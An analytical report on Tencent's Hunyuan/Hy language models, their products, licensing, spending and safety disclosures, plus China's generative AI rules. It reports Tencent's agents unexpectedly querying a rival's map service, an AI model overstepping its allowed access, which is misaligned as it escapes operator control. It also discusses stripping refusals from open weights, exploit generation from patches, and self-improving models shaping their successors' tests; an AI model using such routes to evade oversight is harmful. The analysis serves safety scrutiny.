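# Tencent: Hunyuan models, AI strategy and safety posture

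## Tencent's models, products and AI strategy

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It runs the messaging and payments app WeChat (Weixin in mainland China), the older messenger QQ, a cloud business and one of the largest video-game businesses in the world. WeChat and Weixin together had 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026, according to Tencent's third-quarter results filing, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Revenue that quarter was CNY207.3 billion (about $31 billion), of which 47% came from games, subscriptions and social networking, 31% from financial and business services, including cloud, and 21% from advertising. AI products are still mostly a cost, and Tencent said in its 2025 annual results that its older businesses fund its AI researchers and infrastructure.

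Hunyuan is Tencent's family of AI models for text, images, video and 3D objects. Since early 2026, Tencent has mostly used the short name Hy for the language models. The public uses the models through Tencent's products: Yuanbao, a consumer assistant similar to ChatGPT; WorkBuddy, an agent for office tasks; CodeBuddy, a similar agent for programmers; and Xiaowei, a newer assistant within WeChat.

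Tencent also releases its main models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study it or train it further. This matters for safety because Tencent can filter and monitor what people do in Yuanbao, but cannot monitor or recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

### The language models

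Tencent launched the first Hunyuan model in September 2023. Hunyuan-Large followed in November 2024 with open weights and a mixture-of-experts design, which the later flagships share. This design divides most layers into many parallel blocks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token (a word fragment, the unit in which language models read and write) and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

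Tencent's *Hy4-preview*, the model card for the August 2026 release, describes a model with 78 layers. The first is dense, and each of the other 77 contains 256 routed experts and one shared expert. In each of these 77 layers, every token passes through the shared expert and eight of the routed experts. About 6% of the model's parameters, 49 billion of 770 billion, are therefore active on any one token, compared with 13% in Hunyuan-Large.

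| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | December 2025 | 406 billion | 32 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy3 preview | 23 April 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy3 | 6 July 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens |
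| Hy4 | 4 November 2026 (weights 20 November) | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million tokens |

Hunyuan 2.0, which Tencent put into Yuanbao and its knowledge-base app ima, had 406 billion parameters, according to Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025). Hy3 preview was more than a quarter smaller. When the finished Hy3 launched in July, Tencent (2026) said that the model performed like flagship models two to five times its size. The company attributed the improvement over the preview to better data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Seven weeks later, Tencent (2026) released Hy4 preview, which was more than two and a half times as large as Hy3 and had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) about four times as long.

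Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights came sixteen days later with a safety evaluation card. Hy4 handles images and video as well as text. Tencent had separately released the weights of Hy4 flash, a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tencent's *Hunyuan-4B-Pretrain* lists four much smaller dense models from July 2025, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the smallest meant for devices with little computing power.

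### Video and 3D models

HunyuanVideo, which Tencent released on 3 December 2024, generates short video clips from a written description. Version 1.5 followed in November 2025. Tencent's 3D models turn a text prompt or a picture into a textured digital object that a designer can use in a game or 3D print. When Tencent opened its 3D engine to users worldwide in November 2025, it also listed online retail, advertising and film effects as uses, and reported more than 3 million downloads of the open 3D models since November 2024. Individuals got 20 free generations a day, and businesses could connect their own software to the engine through Tencent's cloud. In March 2026 Tencent Cloud partnered with CGTrader, a marketplace for digital 3D objects with over 12 million users.

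### From the community licence to Apache 2.0

Tencent changed its approach to licensing open weights in 2026. Earlier releases commonly came under its own "community licence". The version for the image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) permits use everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The exclusion also covers output, so a user who makes a picture with the model in Singapore has no right under the licence to display it in France. A company whose products had more than 100 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for a separate licence, which Tencent may refuse. Nobody may use the model or its output to improve another developer's AI.

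HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan 3D 2.0 carried the same territorial exclusion, though Tencent (2025) set a far lower user limit for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, at one million a month. Tencent also released language models under the community licence, including the 7-billion-parameter model of July 2025 (European Open Source AI Index, *Hunyuan*). The licence includes no explanation for excluding the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A wish to avoid European and Korean AI law would explain part of it, but the United Kingdom has no comparable statute.

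Hy3, Hy4 preview and Hy4 all use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone in any country may use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. The earlier territorial exclusion, user limit and ban on improving other models no longer apply, so a developer in Berlin or Seoul, who previously had no licence, now has a full one.

The switch to Apache 2.0 also removed Tencent's acceptable-use policy. Under its twenty items, users agreed, among other things, not to write malware, impersonate people without consent, use the model for military purposes, circumvent its safeguards, or let it make high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as policing, medicine and credit. The practical loss is probably small, because Tencent could rarely have known what a downloader was doing, and a contract would do little to stop someone planning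 a ransomware attack. But the only restraint Tencent itself now places on a downloaded copy of Hy4 is whatever refusals it trained into the weights, and a downloader can try to train those away.

### Yuanbao and DeepSeek

In February 2025 Tencent added R1, a reasoning model from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, to its Yuanbao assistant. DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier with open weights and a permissive licence, and demand for it in China was very high. Tencent had computing capacity and could reach more than a billion people, but it had no model as popular as R1. Adding R1 let it offer the model people wanted while its own caught up. Tencent also added DeepSeek to WeChat that year.

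By September 2025 Yuanbao had 32 million monthly users, third in China behind ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek's own app, according to the investor site Parameter's *Tencent stock gaming and AI propel earnings past Wall Street expectations*. DeepSeek's popularity surely helped, but its share of the growth can't be determined from the total, which also reflects Tencent's advertising.

Caixin's *Tencent Unveils New AI Model to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) reported in April that Yuanbao would switch its "primary underlying model" from DeepSeek to Tencent's new in-house model, Hy3 preview. Caixin's AI-generated digest of the article describes this as a replacement, which goes further than the reporting. A new primary model means a new default, but it remains unclear whether users can still select DeepSeek.

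The same digest cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile for March 2026, when Yuanbao had 57.35 million monthly users. It trailed DeepSeek's app, Alibaba's Qwen assistant (166 million) and Doubao (345 million). Yuanbao gained only 8.2 million users in the first quarter despite heavy promotion, while Doubao gained 100 million and Qwen 126 million. If these are net gains, Qwen started the year behind Yuanbao and finished the quarter with nearly three times as many users. The count predates Yuanbao's switch to Hy3 preview, so it doesn't reflect any effect of the new model.

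Tencent's third-quarter filing reports that WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 10 million tokens per person, far more than anyone reads or types, because agents reread files and call tools over many steps. Tencent believes WorkBuddy is the most heavily used AI product in China, measured in tokens. On the November earnings call, covered in Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), president Martin Lau said WorkBuddy's annualized revenue, based on the previous seven days, was more than $500 million.

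Xiaowei has reached 30 million daily users in a limited rollout, and Tencent wants to offer it to everyone on WeChat. It runs on a specialised vision-language model that management said is cheap enough to serve all 1.4 billion users for less per quarter than Yuanbao cost earlier in the year. Tencent hopes to earn the money back through the businesses around WeChat, which already bring in several hundred billion yuan a year. Management would consider an extra 10% or 20% a good return.

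### Yao Shunyu and the rebuild

Yao Shunyu is in charge of Tencent's models. *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes him as a former OpenAI researcher. According to Caixin, Tencent made him chief AI scientist in December 2025. His team then rebuilt the systems for pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text) and for reinforcement learning. Tencent (2026) dates the start of this work to February in its April release and to late January in its July release. The first result, Hy3 preview, came less than three months after the work began.

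Tencent gave three principles for the rebuild: all-round ability instead of a few strengths, evaluation that goes beyond standard benchmarks, and low running costs through designing the model together with the software that serves it. Much of the method is what Tencent calls co-design with its products. Teams put an early version into WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and Yuanbao, see where it fails, and train the next version on similar work. For Hy4 preview, Tencent's own software engineers, game developers, financial analysts and security experts helped build the training data. The company reports that daily token use of Hy3 preview rose twentyfold between April and July, and that the number of WorkBuddy users who actively chose it grew sixfold.

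Tencent deliberately releases models early to get feedback. The Hy4 preview card says that the model reasons for too long on complex tasks and checks its own work too much, and that Tencent "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". This is a reasonable way to find out that a spreadsheet agent is slow, but it is less suited to harmful faults, because a preview with open weights stays in circulation after its successor has fixed those faults.

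Huxiu's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026) (roughly, "Hy4: very good, very Tencent"), a commentary on Hy4 preview, accuses the old Hunyuan team of tuning models to well-known public tests until the scores were no longer a good guide to ordinary use. The commentator also mentions a hard-won rule that the new team need not look at leaderboards for at least a year. In a Reddit Q&A on 21 November, users asked why Tencent had published no results on some common benchmarks. The team answered that scores on these had saturated and that it preferred newer and harder tests, as reported in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

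Tencent offers its own tests in place of public scores. In one, 163 internal experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had written them, and they rated Hy4 preview slightly above two Chinese rivals. Blind comparison on real tasks is good practice, but the raters work for Tencent and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The company still cites some rankings, and the product news in its results filing opens with Hy4's first place among Chinese models on a public leaderboard for agents.

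### Chips and capital spending

Tencent was late to spend heavily on computing. Its capital expenditure fell by 24% to CNY13 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while chip supply was limiting growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. The results filing implies capital expenditure of about CNY32 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and gives CNY52.8 billion for the second. In the third quarter, it reached CNY81.4 billion (about $12 billion), up 527% from a year earlier.

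Tencent went from CNY102.4 billion in net cash in September 2025 to CNY13.7 billion in net debt twelve months later. Third-quarter free cash flow was minus CNY69.1 billion, but would have been plus CNY16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power, according to TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Adjusted operating profit fell 6% to CNY68.1 billion. It would have been CNY83.3 billion without the new AI products (Hy, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and Xiaowei). Chief strategy officer James Mitchell expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline.

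Tencent faces a shortage of advanced chips despite its spending. In Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, Lau called the supply restrictions a hurdle for every Chinese developer, whether it builds computing capacity abroad or rents it. He said Chinese chips can handle inference, the running of a finished model, and Mitchell said they already run efficient models such as Hy4 flash well. But the restrictions hinder training, and Lau warned that Tencent's next model may take longer to arrive. Meanwhile, the Hunyuan team told Reddit users that it expects the next generation to have far more parameters. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Tencent finds more training hardware or uses what it has much more efficiently. The team said it is making the most of existing resources.

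### A borrowed architecture

The Huxiu commentary makes the sharper complaint that Tencent did not design much of Hy4. Hy3 used a more conventional attention mechanism and 192 experts per layer. For Hy4 preview, Tencent dropped that design and adopted large parts of other Chinese developers' published work. Tencent acknowledges this in the model card with the words "inspired by DeepSeek and GLM" (GLM is the model family of the Beijing company Zhipu).

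Attention relates each token in a text to the ones before it, and in its ordinary form the computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's sparse version adds a lightweight indexer that scores the earlier tokens, then runs the full calculation only on the highest scorers. In Hy4 preview, that is 2,048 tokens out of up to a million. Zhipu's IndexCache reduces the computation further by letting several layers reuse one selection. The commentator traces two more parts to DeepSeek, the extra layer that drafts tokens for the main model to check and a simplified version of the widened channels that carry information between layers.

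On this view, Tencent is an integrator that assembles models from others' designs and adds its own data, post-training and product links. The commentator grants that the assembly took good judgement, but finds that the gains are concentrated in tool use and engineering and are much smaller in mathematics and pure reasoning. He also thinks Tencent depends on DeepSeek's publications and would be left with the last generation's designs if they stopped.

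The commentary jokes that Tencent doesn't simply run DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash because investors want something to show for the capital spending and an expensive team needs work to do. Its serious argument is that WorkBuddy constantly records where an agent fails, and Tencent can use that record to improve a model only if it controls the weights. This is a weaker case for building in-house than it seems, because Tencent could also take a rival's open weights and train them further on the same data. Pre-training its own models does give Tencent control over their size, their release dates and all of their training data. It also means that Tencent could keep training Hy models, though on an ageing design, if DeepSeek and Zhipu did not release the weights of their next models.

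## What Tencent says and discloses about safety

Tencent published a system card for Hy4 on 20 November 2026, the same day it released the model's weights. The card is Tencent's own account of how it tested the model for safety, what it found and which risks it knows of, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Phoenix news site. Neither that report nor TechNode's includes any of the results. Tencent's more widely reported statements about Hy4's safety date from the launch on 4 November and concern cyberattacks and biological harm.

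### The system card and earlier releases

Tencent offered Hy4 through its apps and cloud before it published the card, which is a fairly small problem while a model runs only on Tencent's servers. The card arrived in time for developers deciding whether to build on the Hy4 weights, but outside researchers had no chance to check Tencent's findings before the release of the weights became irreversible.

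Tencent described the Hy4 card as continuing its practice of publishing safety evaluations alongside its models. Hy4 preview doesn't fit that description well. Tencent's August announcement of the preview doesn't mention safety testing, and the preview's model card has no safety section and lists only performance limitations. The preview's weights had been public for twelve weeks when the Hy4 card came out.

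Tencent released Hy4 flash, the smaller model, in a similar way. It published the weights on 18 November, two days before the Hy4 card. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026) lists the versions and deployment materials that came with the weights, but no safety evaluation.

Both November releases included a base model, which is the network after pre-training but before the developer teaches it to follow instructions in conversation. Developers normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in that later stage, so someone who wants Hy4 without its refusals can start from the base model instead of training them away. Any protection in the base model has to come from what Tencent left out of the training data.

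### Cybersecurity: what Tencent kept and what it removed

Tencent says the only security material it used to train Hy4 was defensive. It kept data on repairing vulnerabilities and writing proof-of-concept code, and removed data on exploitation, reverse engineering and penetration, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), a launch-day report by a Chinese technology outlet. A proof of concept is a short program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it, for instance by making a browser crash. Exploitation goes further and uses the flaw to take control. Reverse engineering means working out how a program works without its source code, and penetration testing means breaking into a system, usually with the owner's permission, to find its weak points.

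The reasoning is that a software maintainer needs to confirm a flaw and fix it, but doesn't need to seize anyone's computer. A model trained only to confirm and fix flaws should therefore help defenders more than intruders. It is also less useful to defenders who do penetration testing and to analysts who reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does. Tencent accepted that loss while AI-driven attacks were causing alarm around the world. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) notes that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had limited the offensive abilities of its newest model a month earlier.

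According to 智东西, Tencent removed training material to avoid raising the model's offensive cyber abilities. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) makes the measure sound stronger than it is, reporting that Tencent "stripped out cyber-hacking capabilities". Hy4 may still have learned some of these skills, because a model can acquire a skill from related ones, and Tencent trained it heavily in long programming tasks, which draw on much of the same knowledge of how software fails. Hy4 can also search the web and read up to a million tokens at once, so a user could give it the manuals that Tencent left out.

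The effect of the filtering also depends on which data Tencent filtered. General pre-training text normally includes some discussion of hacking, so the model would have a real gap in its knowledge if Tencent cleaned that text too. The gap would be much smaller if Tencent only left attack material out of the specialised security data it added later. Neither Reuters nor 智东西 reports which it did.

Defensive and offensive work are hardest to separate when it comes to proof-of-concept code. When a vendor fixes a flaw, it usually publishes a patch and a short advisory, and an attacker who can work out the flaw from these can target anyone who hasn't updated. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) describes a test of this. The firm gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, the advisories and patches for hundreds of fixed flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. GLM-5.3 produced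 at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. Of the flaws for which it built a working exploit, 80% had no public exploit it could have copied. The median cost was $25.42.

In one case GLM-5.3 reproduced a memory flaw in the Linux kernel, and Anyday's system then achieved local privilege escalation, which gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers. The run cost $48.65. Anyday sells security tools and so benefits from alarm, and it doesn't give the exact number of flaws it tried, so the success rate is unknown. Turning a crash into a takeover also takes further work, but the kernel case shows how directly one can lead to the other. Tencent kept the first step, reproducing the flaw, in Hy4's training.

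GLM-5.3 is a reasonable comparison for Hy4 because it scored almost as high as Hy4 preview in Tencent's blind test (2.92 against 2.99 out of 4). This doesn't show that Hy4 can do what GLM-5.3 did, but running the same test on Hy4 would take few resources and be more informative than a description of the training data.

OpenAI set a stricter rule than Tencent on proof-of-concept code. It limited GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching and blocked requests for proof-of-concept exploits, as The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports. OpenAI had found that the model could develop exploits, including two for previously unknown flaws. Hy4 is a weaker model, which may justify Tencent's looser rule. OpenAI can also tighten or relax its block at any time, whereas Tencent had to set its rule before it released the weights.

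Tencent also tested the finished model. Its security staff found no sign of a heightened risk that people would use Hy4 to hack software or bypass protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The finding is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't give the baseline. If Tencent compared Hy4 with its predecessor, the new model could be no riskier and still be useful to criminals.

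The test also covers only the version of Hy4 that Tencent released, which others can modify. Tencent supplies resources for fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Someone with a collection of exploits could fine-tune Hy4 on them to teach it part of what Tencent withheld. Withholding knowledge is still a better barrier than training a model to refuse, because the attacker has to supply the material and pay for the computing, although guides to exploitation and reverse engineering are easy to find.

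An attacker might also prefer Hy4 preview. Tencent worked with its own security experts, among others, on the preview's training data, and neither the announcement nor the model card mentions leaving out attack material. The exclusion may therefore do more to limit later Hy models than to reduce the danger from those already released.

### The biology review

For biology, Tencent instead reviewed what the finished model could do. In-house experts audited its trajectories, the step-by-step records of its work on a task. They found that it understood basic biology well but had limited ability to turn that knowledge into experiments someone could carry out. 智东西 reports that Tencent found Hy4 clearly behind the leading models in designing open-ended experiments. Tencent had not found that the model makes it significantly easier to cause biological or chemical harm.

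It makes sense to focus on whether a model can help with practical work, because textbook facts are available to anyone and a model that merely knows them adds little danger. Practical work is harder, since a would-be attacker has to choose materials, put steps in order and work out why an experiment failed. If Hy4 really is poor at helping with that, Tencent's conclusion is probably right for now.

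However, the conclusion is hard to check because the published account leaves out how many experts took part, which tasks they set and how hard they tried to draw out the model's best work. Reading trajectories also relies on the experts' judgement of whether a plan would succeed, and the experts work for Tencent, which had already announced it would release the weights. A more direct test would give laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with Hy4 and one with only a search engine, and compare how far each group got.

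The comparison with leading models is less reassuring than it sounds because Tencent can't monitor downloaded copies of Hy4. Someone with bad intentions could find Hy4 more useful than the best closed models, even if it is weaker in biology.

Hy4 is also better at computational biology than the review might suggest. With Tencent's research agent Hyra 2.0, it developed HyCell, a model that represents the state of individual cells. HyCell roughly matched the best existing model on seven cell datasets that weren't in its training data, with about one-fourteenth as many parameters. HyCell has no evident use as a weapon, but it shows that Hy4 can help build specialised biological software, an ability that a review of laboratory plans wouldn't capture. BigGo Finance mentions a separate AI safety report, backed by large Chinese technology companies, that warned about AI's growing ability to design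 pathogens.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has warned that AI will soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also create risks of bioweapons and new pandemics. His warning is about future models, so it is compatible with Tencent's statement that Hy4's abilities remain well below high-risk thresholds. But if Yao is right, Tencent will learn little from a review of Hy4 about its next model, which it expects to be considerably larger. The company would have to decide in advance which result would make it keep the weights private.

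### Models that help build models

In August, Tencent announced that Hy4 preview had helped to optimise its own training methods, data strategies, evaluation frameworks and operators (the small computing routines from which a model is built). According to Tencent, the model proposed changes, ran experiments and used the results in further rounds. The company called this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

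The August figure is for inference. Hy4 preview analysed bottlenecks in its own serving system and made changes such as merging several operations into one and reducing the time chips spend exchanging data. This raised throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, by 31.8%, so the same hardware can serve each token in about 24% less time. A November figure is for training. Hy4, working with Hyra 2.0, sped up pre-training of a smaller internal model with the same architecture by 20.1%, which shortens a training run by about 17%.

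These are useful gains for a company short of training chips, but they are weak evidence of recursive improvement, in which a better model helps build a better successor, which then speeds up the work again. Tencent has reported two separate efficiency gains, each measured against a different baseline, and the size of such a gain depends partly on how well engineers had tuned the system beforehand. The November result also comes from a small model and may not carry over to one the size of Hy4. According to 智东西, Tencent acknowledges that Hy4 is still well behind the best closed models on the company's hardest internal tests, including those for developing models.

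Even so, as models take over more of the research, developers may release new versions faster than anyone can test them, and may understand less of what changed between them. Tencent's reference to evaluation frameworks is especially relevant to safety because, if a model helps design the tests for its successor, an error in its work could hide a fault in the successor from the staff who rely on those tests.

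Tencent presents all this as a research achievement. Its November announcement lists the "next stage" of recursive self-improvement under scientific research, next to HyCell, while its section on safeguards emphasises cybersecurity and biology. The Hy4 preview announcement describes the early loop but mentions no limit on what the model may change or human approval of its changes. Tencent may well have such controls, since engineers rarely let an agent alter a production system unchecked.

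### The Amap incident

In October Tencent disclosed unexpected behaviour by AI agents it was using to test other companies' models. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had looked for information in Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control over agents' internet access and closer monitoring, InternetUA reports.

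Tencent deserves credit for acknowledging the incident and naming a remedy. However, it ran the agents and decided what they could reach, so the point about Hunyuan is a weaker defence than it appears. The promised controls would apply to any model, and they matter more now because Hy4 is the first Hy model that can operate a computer through both its graphical interface and command line.

### Principles, red lines and internal governance

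The undated *Tencent Responsible AI Principles* sets out Tencent's general position. The first principle is that AI should always serve humanity. In the others, the company commits to refine how it manages risks such as privacy breaches, unfair algorithms and misuse, identify and respond to risks from research through to operation, tell users what its AI can't do, and work with the industry on standards.

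Most of these principles are too general for anyone to establish that Tencent had broken them. The principle on identifying risks comes closest to a firm rule, because it mentions "setting safety red lines". A red line would be a result or an ability that obliges the company to stop. For example, Tencent could commit to withholding the weights of any model that helps novices complete a dangerous biological laboratory procedure they would otherwise fail. The principles don't define any red lines or specify who decides when a model has crossed one.

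Tencent also says that Hy4 is well below high-risk thresholds in biology, but it hasn't published those thresholds or the tests behind them, so the claim amounts to the company's opinion that Hy4 is safe enough to release. If Tencent published both, outsiders could judge how far below the thresholds Hy4 is and whether the company keeps to them when a stronger model is ready.

Tencent's environmental, social and governance report, filed in April 2025, also has a chapter on AI safety governance, alongside chapters on privacy and data security. The report predates Yao's appointment and the rebuild of the models, so it doesn't cover how the company decided to release Hy4.

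Tencent Research Institute, the company's think tank, has a separate set of ethical principles called ARCC, under which AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Open weights make Hy4 more available, since anyone with enough hardware can run it for free. They also make the model much harder to control, because Tencent can't correct or switch off a downloaded copy.

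## Chinese AI rules and Tencent's record under them

Tencent decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release with open weights, but it needs the government's agreement to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them that July, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

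Article 2 of the Interim Measures (2023) covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The Measures therefore don't apply when Tencent trains and tests a Hy model internally, but they do apply to Yuanbao.

### From model to public chatbot

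Article 17 also requires the provider of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), from the law firm Han Kun, explains both duties. In practice there are now two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the model. The Guangzhou government's guide to both describes the procedure in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen.

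The algorithm filing goes through a CAC website. The company registers itself, then submits a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, an account of how it manages that security, and a public summary of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts. The model filing is more demanding and comes before launch:

1. The company asks the provincial office of the CAC for the filing form.
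2. It assesses the model and assembles the documents, which include the security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives the office test accounts, some with its additional content controls and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
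5. The national CAC repeats the review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

The model filing works more like a licence than a notification, because two levels of government can reject it. An app that just calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration, without a security assessment report.

The difference matters for Yuanbao, which has run on DeepSeek's models as well as Tencent's own. When Tencent added DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, the guidance in use was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Under that guidance, providers building on another company's model were to use one that had been filed.

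By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 apps in the first two months of 2026. Local governments pay companies to complete the filing, with Shenzhen's Longgang district offering up to CNY500,000 per filed model, according to the practitioners' guide *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026).

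The CAC publishes the filing numbers, and an app must display the name and number of the filed model it uses (Zhitong Finance, 2025). Users can check whether a particular Tencent service is on the register. The security assessment report goes to the regulator, so users can see from the number that a model passed but not how well it performed.

### What the national standard tests

The detailed test is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Tencent is not among the organisations that drafted it, which include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

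The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

| Risk group | Types | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
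| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The minimums total 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about the first two groups. The company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870 or more.

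To test a model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Human reviewers and automated tools each run this check, and the model has to pass both. The standard defines model output as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company can't reach 90% by adding a keyword filter to a model that gives unsafe answers.

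The pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 about trade secrets. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model that got all ten wrong would have made only a tenth of the errors allowed.

A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

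The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore has to train it to discuss these subjects in a way that passes the first test, because a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

The company also has to refresh its question banks every month and reassess the model after any important update. Tencent released four versions of its flagship language model between April and November 2026, so it should have to reassess often. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when companies release models so quickly.

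### The gap on severe misuse

In its 2024 guidance, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this passage. The 2025 standard drops the passage and doesn't mention malware or biological or chemical weapons.

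Some of the 31 risks could still cover dangerous answers. Instructions for a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or other people's health, and Tencent is free to include questions about them in its bank. But a 90% pass mark makes very little sense for weapons, where one complete answer could be enough to cause serious harm, though it makes sense for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm. The test also checks only whether an answer contains forbidden content, not whether the model can help a novice do something they couldn't otherwise do, which Tencent's own biology review tried to address.

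The standard also fits agents poorly. It relies on asking questions and judging the generated content, but WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy open files, run programs and act over many steps. An agent could delete the wrong folder without generating any text that breaks the rules.

### Labels on AI-made content

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, where the rules require it, a visible or audible notice. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it. The standard makes correct labelling of images and videos part of the model assessment.

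Tencent has duties as both a provider and a platform. It has to label the files that Yuanbao's image generator and Hunyuan video services produce, and it has to check for labels when someone posts a clip from another company's generator on WeChat. Checking is harder because a screenshot or screen recording usually loses the original metadata, and Tencent then has to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection.

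Regulators have made labelling an enforcement priority. In February 2026 they cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The campaign covered the whole industry and is not evidence of how well Tencent labels its content.

### New rules in 2026

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they exclude question-answering, customer service and work assistants. They therefore should not cover WorkBuddy or most uses of Yuanbao, but would probably cover a Yuanbao character designed to be a user's friend.

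A companion service may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI, and must intervene when a user seems suicidal. They must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, which any successful Tencent product would do quickly. App stores, including Tencent's Android store, must check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings.

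The fines are tiny for a company of Tencent's size. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is CNY200,000 (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. Tencent earned that much revenue about every eight seconds in the third quarter. In serious cases, the authorities can also order the service to stop, which would cost Tencent far more.

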